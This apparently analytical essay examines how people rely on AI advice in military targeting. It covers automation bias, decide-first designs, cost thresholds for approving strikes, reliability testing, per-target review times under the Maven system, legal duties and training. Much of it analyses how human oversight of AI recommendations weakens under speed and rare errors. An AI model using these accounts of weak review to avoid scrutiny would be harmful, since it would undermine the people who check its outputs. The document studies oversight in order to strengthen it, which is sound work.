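Cohen and colleagues also used the existing answers to the visual puzzles to calculate afterwards how accurate a rule applied by software would have been. The software would have accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's. Accuracy would have been about 70%, compared with 61% for the people who saw those probabilities and decided for themselves. Nobody has shown that this result would carry over to a new setting with different errors.

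### Answering before seeing the advice

In a decide-first design, people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. The aim is to make them examine the evidence and to stop the advice from shaping what they notice in it.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design and two related ones, one in which people had to wait for the advice and one in which they had to ask for it. With these designs, taken together, participants accepted wrong advice less often than with ordinary explanations. They tended to like the more effective designs less.

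In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found a drawback to having people answer before they see the AI's answer. Radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first seems to have made them more attached to their answers in general.

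Cohen and colleagues used a decide-first design in another experiment, in which 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Accuracy was 37% before any help, 50% after the AI's answer appeared and 49% after an explanation followed, although the explanation raised participants' confidence. Many participants kept wrong answers when the AI offered a better one, even though they knew it had been right about 76% of the time. Each additional point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting answer by about 42%.

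Whether the design pays off depends on how good the AI is. Suppose it reduces the share of right advice that people follow from 95% to 85%, and the share of wrong advice from 80% to 50%. In the earlier notation, $H$ falls by 0.10 and $F$ by 0.30, so accuracy improves only if

$$0.30\,(1-a) > 0.10\,a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a < 0.75.$$

Answering before seeing the AI's advice raises people's accuracy from 65% to 71% when the AI is right 60% of the time, but lowers it from 87.5% to 81.5% when the AI is right 90% of the time. If following wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting right advice, answering first is worthwhile up to an AI accuracy of about 94%.

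Participants in the two aircraft experiments also had to answer before seeing the AI's advice. This may be one reason so few of them followed wrong advice, and the rates could be higher on a system that shows its label immediately, as Maven does. The comparison between cadets and civilians is unaffected, because both groups answered first.

### Why some experiments find bias and others aversion

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. *Black Box Warfare* measured a preference between two sources, the nine-country experiment measured switching, and the cadet study counted outcomes but seems to have mixed agreement with rejection. Differences in the situations studied explain more of the disagreement.

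The effect of AI advice can depend on the task. The Australian trainees could watch the person themselves, and the labels added little. Someone approving a strike from a headquarters may have only the file the system supplies, and so less information that could contradict it. In Cohen and colleagues' two tasks, the same kind of explanation helped with one problem and not the other.

**Stakes.** Suppose a mistaken strike does harm $C$ and letting a real target go does harm $B$. Approval is justified only if the chance $p$ that the target is sound satisfies

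$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If a mistake is ten times as bad as a missed target, a commander should accept a recommendation only when it has more than a 91% chance of being right. A commander who rejects 100 recommendations that each have an 85% chance of being right will reject about 85 right ones. An experimenter might count these as algorithm aversion, although each rejection was justified because 85% is below the threshold.

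The same threshold could explain why the Israeli participants preferred human analysts more strongly when collateral damage was high. If they thought analysts were right 93% of the time and the AI 88%, they would approve targets from both when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, because the threshold is then 50%. If high collateral damage raised the threshold to 91%, they would approve only the analysts' targets, even if they trusted the AI as much as before.

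**Skill.** People who are good at a task have more reason to keep their own answer, and the aircraft experiments and visual puzzles fit this pattern. But expertise can also make people too dismissive of advice. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people often preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. National security professionals discounted the algorithm's advice more than the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

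**Time.** The harder rounds of the nine-country experiment, which had a shorter time limit and hid more of the aircraft, raised switching by about 3 percentage points. Because both changed together, it is unclear how much of the increase was due to time. None of these studies reproduced the pressure of a long target list. A passage of *Black Box Warfare*, quoted in a reader's comment on the Schneier on Security post, mentions reports from Gaza that operators approved suggestions from an Israeli system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. If so, rapid approval would reflect policy more than bias in individual operators.

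In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who watched an algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a person. The Australian trainees reported the same reaction.

In war, the results of a decision may arrive late and have several possible causes. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with 26 people who commanded aircraft in a naval game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another how many for attack, and each decision affected the later ones. Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one. They often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the loss. Half of the players saw a confidence score with each recommendation, but it measured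 how strongly the software favoured its chosen action, not the chance that the action would succeed.

Experiments also rarely reproduce responsibility for a decision. Dobos and colleagues describe a worry called moral buffering, in which people defer to a machine partly because doing so spreads the blame if something goes wrong. Participants who click on a video face no such blame. In a real unit, responsibility could also make officers defer less, if they expect to be asked at an inquiry why they trusted a computer.

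The experiments also contained far more wrong advice than an operator would tolerate in service. About half of the aircraft recommendations, four in ten of Cohen and colleagues' AI answers, and half of the labels shown to the Australian trainees were wrong. If a fielded system makes one error in 1,000 labels and an operator checks 50 a day, the first error will take about 20 working days to appear on average, and by then the operator may have stopped looking closely. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

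Short experiments in which the system often errs are therefore likely to make people suspicious of it, while months with a reliable system may make them complacent. None of the military studies lasted long enough to test this, and none measured how often people miss something the system fails to flag. In the aircraft rounds without a recommendation, for example, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers could not see whether participants had started to wait for a warning.

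## Rules for acting on AI advice and tests of whether they work

People respond to the same AI advice very differently, so an armed force may want a rule for when to act on it. Such a rule needs a threshold and evidence that the system's figures are accurate enough to compare with that threshold.

### From a probability to a decision

The threshold given earlier for approving a strike comes from comparing average costs. If a calibrated system gives a vehicle a chance $p$ of being a launcher, an officer who strikes it will do less harm on average than one who leaves it alone only if

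$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{action}} < p\,C_{\text{inaction}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C_{\text{action}}}{C_{\text{action}} + C_{\text{inaction}}},$$

where $C_{\text{action}}$ is the cost of a wrong action and $C_{\text{inaction}}$ the cost of a wrong inaction. If hitting a civilian vehicle is 50 times as bad as letting a launcher go, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%.

In air defence, by contrast, failing to fire can be worse than firing by mistake. The missile symbol in the earlier Patriot illustration had an 18% chance of being a missile. Under this rule, firing is justified only if letting a missile through is more than about 4.6 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A crew defending a crowded base might well judge it to be that much worse, so following the rule would not necessarily have stopped them from firing.

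High thresholds leave little room for miscalibration. Suppose a mistaken strike counts as 50 and a missed launcher as 1, which puts the threshold for striking at about 98%. If the screen shows 98.5% but labels with that figure are right only 95% of the time, a strike has an average loss of $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$, against 0.95 for leaving the vehicle alone. The median calibration error in the review of ultrasound software was 8 percentage points, four times the gap between a 98% threshold and certainty.

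### Looking again

Usually the officer can also wait for better information. For example, a vehicle might have a 90% chance of being a launcher, and a drone might be able to make another pass that identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to earlier ones. If the pass identifies the vehicle as a launcher, the chance rises to 99.4% and the officer strikes; otherwise it falls to 32% and the officer does not.

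| Choice | Average cost, with a missed launcher as 1 |
|---|---|
| Strike now | 5.0 |
| Leave it alone | 0.9 |
| Look again, then decide | 0.3 |

The second pass is worth making if it could change the decision and the delay, fuel use and risk are together less than about 0.6 times as bad as missing a launcher. If the probability that the vehicle is a launcher is below about 72% before the second pass, even another report of "launcher" leaves it short of the 98% threshold. If a dummy would look like a launcher on both passes, the second adds nothing.

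Software can use the same reasoning to decide which cases to refer for another look, which engineers call deferral. If a further check costs $d$ and always gives the right answer, the officer should strike on the existing evidence only when

$$p > 1 - \frac{d}{C_{\text{action}}},$$

and leave the vehicle alone without checking only when $p < d/C_{\text{inaction}}$. With costs of 50 and 1 and a check that costs 0.1, those limits are 99.8% and 10%. Everything in between goes to a reviewer, who needs the time to deal with it and some information that the software lacks.

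### What the formula leaves out

The formula calls for another look only if the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, but the law is stricter. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) notes that this duty is also customary law. An officer who could easily have checked a target and did not may have broken that rule even at 99% confidence. Article 52 requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a building such as a school is not in military use, but it does not give a percentage at which doubt ends.

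The law also limits civilian harm from attacks on correctly identified targets. Attacking a launcher beside a full school may be unlawful even if everyone is certain it is a launcher, because the expected civilian harm could be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Choosing the ratio is the ethical difficulty. A commander who rates a target as valuable enough can lower the threshold to almost any level, and the people a mistake would harm have no say. The formula also covers only one strike at a time. If 1,000 targets each have exactly a 98% chance of being military, all of them meet the threshold, but about 20 will not be military. The formula is still useful as a minimum, because it can show that a probability is too low to act on before anyone considers the legal questions.

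### How many trials a claim of reliability needs

A developer who says that a system is wrong less than once in 1,000 times needs a long test to show it. If the true error rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Error rates that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time are implausible, which gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

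$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A single error during the test raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 150 | about 240 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

Good systems will often fail such a test. A system that errs on average once in 2,000 cases has half the error rate the 0.1% standard allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

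The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames of ten parked trucks are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. The trials must match the conditions of use as well, because distribution shift can invalidate the result. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing under different operational conditions and telling users where the system performs well and badly. Showing an error rate below 0.1% separately in 20 combinations of terrain, weather and sensor would take about 60,000 error-free trials.

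Each new model added to a system needs its own trials. According to Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Maven now includes Grok, a language model from xAI, and thousands of successful trials with Claude would prove little about Grok.

Plans can hardly be tested on this scale, since nobody can fight the same battle 3,000 times. Probasco and colleagues cite research finding that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. They want extra scrutiny for any tool that predicts human behaviour. They also worry about language models sold as all-purpose assistants, because operators will probably use them for tasks on which nobody has tested them.

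Operators and software also need to be tested together. Suppose a system errs in 1% of cases, and its developer argues that operators will catch nine errors in ten, leaving uncaught errors in 0.1% of cases. To show a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, operators would have to catch 29 errors out of 29. At a 1% error rate, 29 errors would take about 2,900 cases to appear, so testers have to plant errors in an exercise. But operators may catch more errors in the exercise than in service, where errors are rare.

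### Eighty-six seconds per target

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. One reviewer working without a break would have had

$$\frac{24 \times 60 \times 60}{1{,}000} = 86.4 \text{ seconds}$$

for each. Published counts for the opening days differ, and so does the result. Amnesty International USA gives a figure that includes Israeli strikes.

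| Source | Targets struck | Period | Seconds per target for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | more than 1,000 | 24 hours | 86 |
| Amnesty International USA | nearly 2,000 | 48 hours | 86 |
| Völkerrechtsblog | nearly 2,000 | 4 days | 173 |
| Woodcock and Dorsey | about 5,000 | 4 days | 69 |

These figures describe a workload, and nobody has published how long the reviews took. There was certainly more than one reviewer. With 20 people on duty around the clock, each target could have had 29 minutes of one person's time. The number needed on duty is

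$$\text{targets per hour} \times \text{hours per review} \times \text{reviewers per target}.$$

Reviewing 1,000 targets a day, with two reviewers each spending half an hour on every target, would require 42 people on duty at any moment. Extra reviewers do not help at a step that only one person can perform. A single commander who had to approve every strike would still have 86 seconds for each. Reviewers who all look at the same database entry can also all miss the same error.

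Checking targets before the war would also have left more time for each remaining review. If staff had fully checked 900 of the targets beforehand, one reviewer would have had more than 14 minutes for each of the other 100. But prepared files go out of date, as reportedly happened with the school struck at Minab. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said in a documentary that staff were supposed to revalidate targets every three to five years, but that facility records had gone years without review. The analyst also said that staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the potential targets in Iran.

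Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He said the tools had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that the time to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures probably describe different steps, and neither shows how long a person spent checking. The statement gives no error rate.

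The head of Central Command has confirmed that people make the final decision to strike, according to the moderator of CFR's *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. It remains unknown how many people reviewed each target, what they looked at, how many targets the AI had proposed, and how often reviewers rejected one. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported during the war that the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee had no clear picture of how AI was being used. Time stamps in Maven might answer some of these questions about the reviews, if the software records when a reviewer opens a file and approves it.

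What a duty to do what is feasible requires depends on how much time there is. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that delay gives people time to verify, to doubt and to make a legal assessment. They fear that if very fast targeting becomes normal, commanders and lawyers will regard fewer checks as feasible. They report that the Pentagon aims to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, one 15-minute review per target would require 250 people on duty at all times. An army that chooses such a pace without enough staff creates its own shortage of time, so it has a weaker excuse for doing fewer checks than one facing an incoming missile.

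Witnesses raised similar concerns on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of US House members without legislative powers. They said that human approval might not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing presented the critics' case but no official answer on staffing or review times.

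### What current rules require

The main US rule on human judgment is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action. Software that recommends a target to a person largely falls outside the directive, but the Pentagon's broader 2020 AI principles apply to it. NATO adopted six principles in its 2021 AI strategy and kept them in the 2024 revision. They affect some of the same software, since CSIS reports that NATO allies also use Maven. Internationally, the law of war is binding, but the 2023 US-led political declaration on military AI is not, though more than 50 states have endorsed it.

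| | Pentagon | NATO principles | International texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Traceable methods and data sources; staff with an appropriate understanding of the technology | Applications that are appropriately understandable and transparent | No explicit rule in Additional Protocol I; auditable methods in the 2023 declaration |
| Testing | Testing within defined uses throughout a system's life; realistic operational tests for autonomous weapons | Testing within defined uses throughout a system's life | Legal review of new weapons under the protocol; rigorous testing in the declaration |
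| Training | Training for operators of autonomous weapons | No separate principle | Training in the declaration, partly to reduce automation bias |
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for autonomous weapons | Clear human responsibility | A duty to verify for those who plan or decide on an attack |

None of these texts sets a maximum error rate, a minimum review time or a test of whether an explanation is faithful. A contractor could supply a saliency map that would look the same for an untrained network and still claim to have made the system understandable.

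The US position became less certain in 2026. The Pentagon issued a new AI strategy memo in January, and Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that it had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. But in June, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still attributed that requirement to the Pentagon's directive. The memo may have changed the department's priorities without changing the directive. The letter also points out that the directive does not define appropriate human judgment and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

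Several members of Congress want to write limits on military AI into law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced *S. 4656* (2026), a bill on secure and accountable use of AI by the Pentagon, on 2 June. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* was introduced in the Senate six days later. In July a bipartisan group proposed human oversight of AI weapons, and Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) called the annual defence policy bill the most likely vehicle for any such limits. A House proposal would go further than the directive. According to a Hudson Institute analyst cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would also require some kind of governance for decision support systems.

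In a letter quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group and its allies ask for a more specific standard, under which a person would approve every target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This is closer to something an inspector could check, though Congress would still have to decide how much time is enough.

A United Nations group of government experts has worked for years on an agreement about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a draft, under discussion in September, that combines prohibitions and regulations and stresses the human role in the use of force. Decision support is part of a separate, newer discussion about military AI in general. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) reports that states and other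 participants met in Geneva on 15–17 June for informal exchanges on that subject. For that meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

### Must a commander have an explanation?

The legal case for explanations starts from the duty to verify. Völkerrechtsblog argues that a commander who relies on reports from others must judge how reliable those reports are, and that this duty extends to the AI that processed them. It cites a report to the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. If a commander cannot see how the software reached a classification, it is doubtful that relying on that classification satisfies the duty. Having a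 human make the final decision does not solve this if opaque or poorly validated software has shaped everything that person sees.

Another argument concerns accountability. Woodcock and Dorsey explain that the lawfulness of a mistaken attack depends on what the commander knew or should have known. When information passes through several models and databases, it becomes harder to trace what was available and who ignored it.

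The opposing view is that a good test record is enough. Armies already use mine-detection dogs, which cannot explain an alert, because trials show how often they are right. NSCAI, a commission that advised Congress on AI and national security, concluded in 2021 that properly designed and tested AI weapons can comply with the law of war if a human commander or operator authorises their use. It also judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure such weapons were safe and reliable, but it reached both conclusions before language models entered targeting software.

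*Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) criticizes the demand for explanations on different grounds. Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer at Americans for Responsible Innovation, expects that if lawyers and compliance officers define trustworthy AI, the money will go into explainability and human approval steps. Plummer thinks these are more likely to ensure that there is someone to blame than to help win a war. Plummer also doubts laboratory testing, which could produce systems that are "elegant, secure… and brittle", and proposes field testing by the people who will use the system. These tests would check whether the system works when the network is down, whether it reduces mental effort, whether a command post can connect it without an engineer, and whether it fails gracefully.

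Those are good questions, but an operator could answer yes to the first three about a system that is often wrong. Testing is also difficult for the cases commanders worry about most. The dog's handler can train on the same kind of mine in similar soil, while an army entering a new theatre may have no trials from similar conditions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Plummer's own organisation, ARI, cautions that models fail without warning outside their training conditions and that operators cannot be relied on to notice. Even when conditions match, an operator cannot tell from an error rate of 1 in 1,000 which case is wrong.

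An explanation might reveal an error in the AI's advice, but only if it accurately reflects how the system reached that advice and the operator can check it. In civilian experiments, explanations have sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong answers. A legal duty to provide explanations could therefore make targeting worse, unless it also required evidence that the explanations help operators reject bad advice.

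Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish the evidence behind a target from the workings of the model. The duty to verify strongly supports requiring that commanders see the evidence: the images, their dates and any conflicting reports. It gives weaker support to requiring that they see how a network weighed the pixels. Völkerrechtsblog itself objects to systems that are "opaque or insufficiently validated", which suggests that validation could meet part of the concern. For accountability, investigators mainly need a log of the model version, the evidence and warnings on the screen, and who approved the strike and when, which software can keep even if nobody can explain the model.

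Some critics reject both remedies. CounterVortex's *Rights groups call to end AI in warfare* reports that in June 2026 more than 200 human rights groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to AI in the steps that lead to a strike. They argued that a "human in the loop" cannot prevent the harm from faster targeting. The figures for review time support their concern about speed, but a halt would also remove uses that might protect civilians, such as software that flags outdated entries for a person to check.

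### Training and trust

The US Air Force and its suppliers largely describe the problem as how to build trust. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, expects simulations and exercises to build trust between operators and semi-autonomous aircraft.

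*'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports a September talk at an Air and Space Forces conference in which Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, described how that trust might develop. Hiatt argued that drones arriving in large numbers leave a battle captain only seconds to act, so the captain has to know beforehand that the weapon will work, cause little collateral damage and save scarce interceptors. People would approve each engagement at first. Later they would start the process and then stay out of it. Hiatt, whose company sells such systems, called the technology "physics fact". Trials can settle whether a beam disables a drone, but the object must also be correctly identified as hostile, which is where the Patriot crews went wrong.

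Major General Luke Cropsey, who is responsible for the Air Force's battle-management programmes, has argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for starting more slowly, with narrow uses in which operators still have a good sense of what the answer should look like and can second-guess the software. Operators' judgement becomes a weaker safeguard as the tasks grow beyond what a person can check.

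Training is still limited. Stanley reported that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million users and had trained over 30,000 people. That is about one user in 40, although others may have had training elsewhere. Some of the platform's agents give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, where a confident mistake could be serious. The Air Force began AI training for all airmen in May, according to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026). *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) describes a later RAND report that proposed short certificates personnel could accumulate over a career.

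Plummer wants Congress to require an assessment of operator trust before any AI system enters production. In 2003, the Patriot might have passed an assessment that measured only trust, because the Army had trained its crews to trust the system. An exercise with planted errors can measure what share of the right advice and what share of the wrong advice a crew follows. If training raises both shares, it has only made the crew more trusting.

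Airports continue such measurements after the course ends. Their software occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a notice that it was a test once the screener has responded. A targeting system could similarly insert outdated or mislabelled entries, provided that it withdrew each one before anyone could order a strike based on it.
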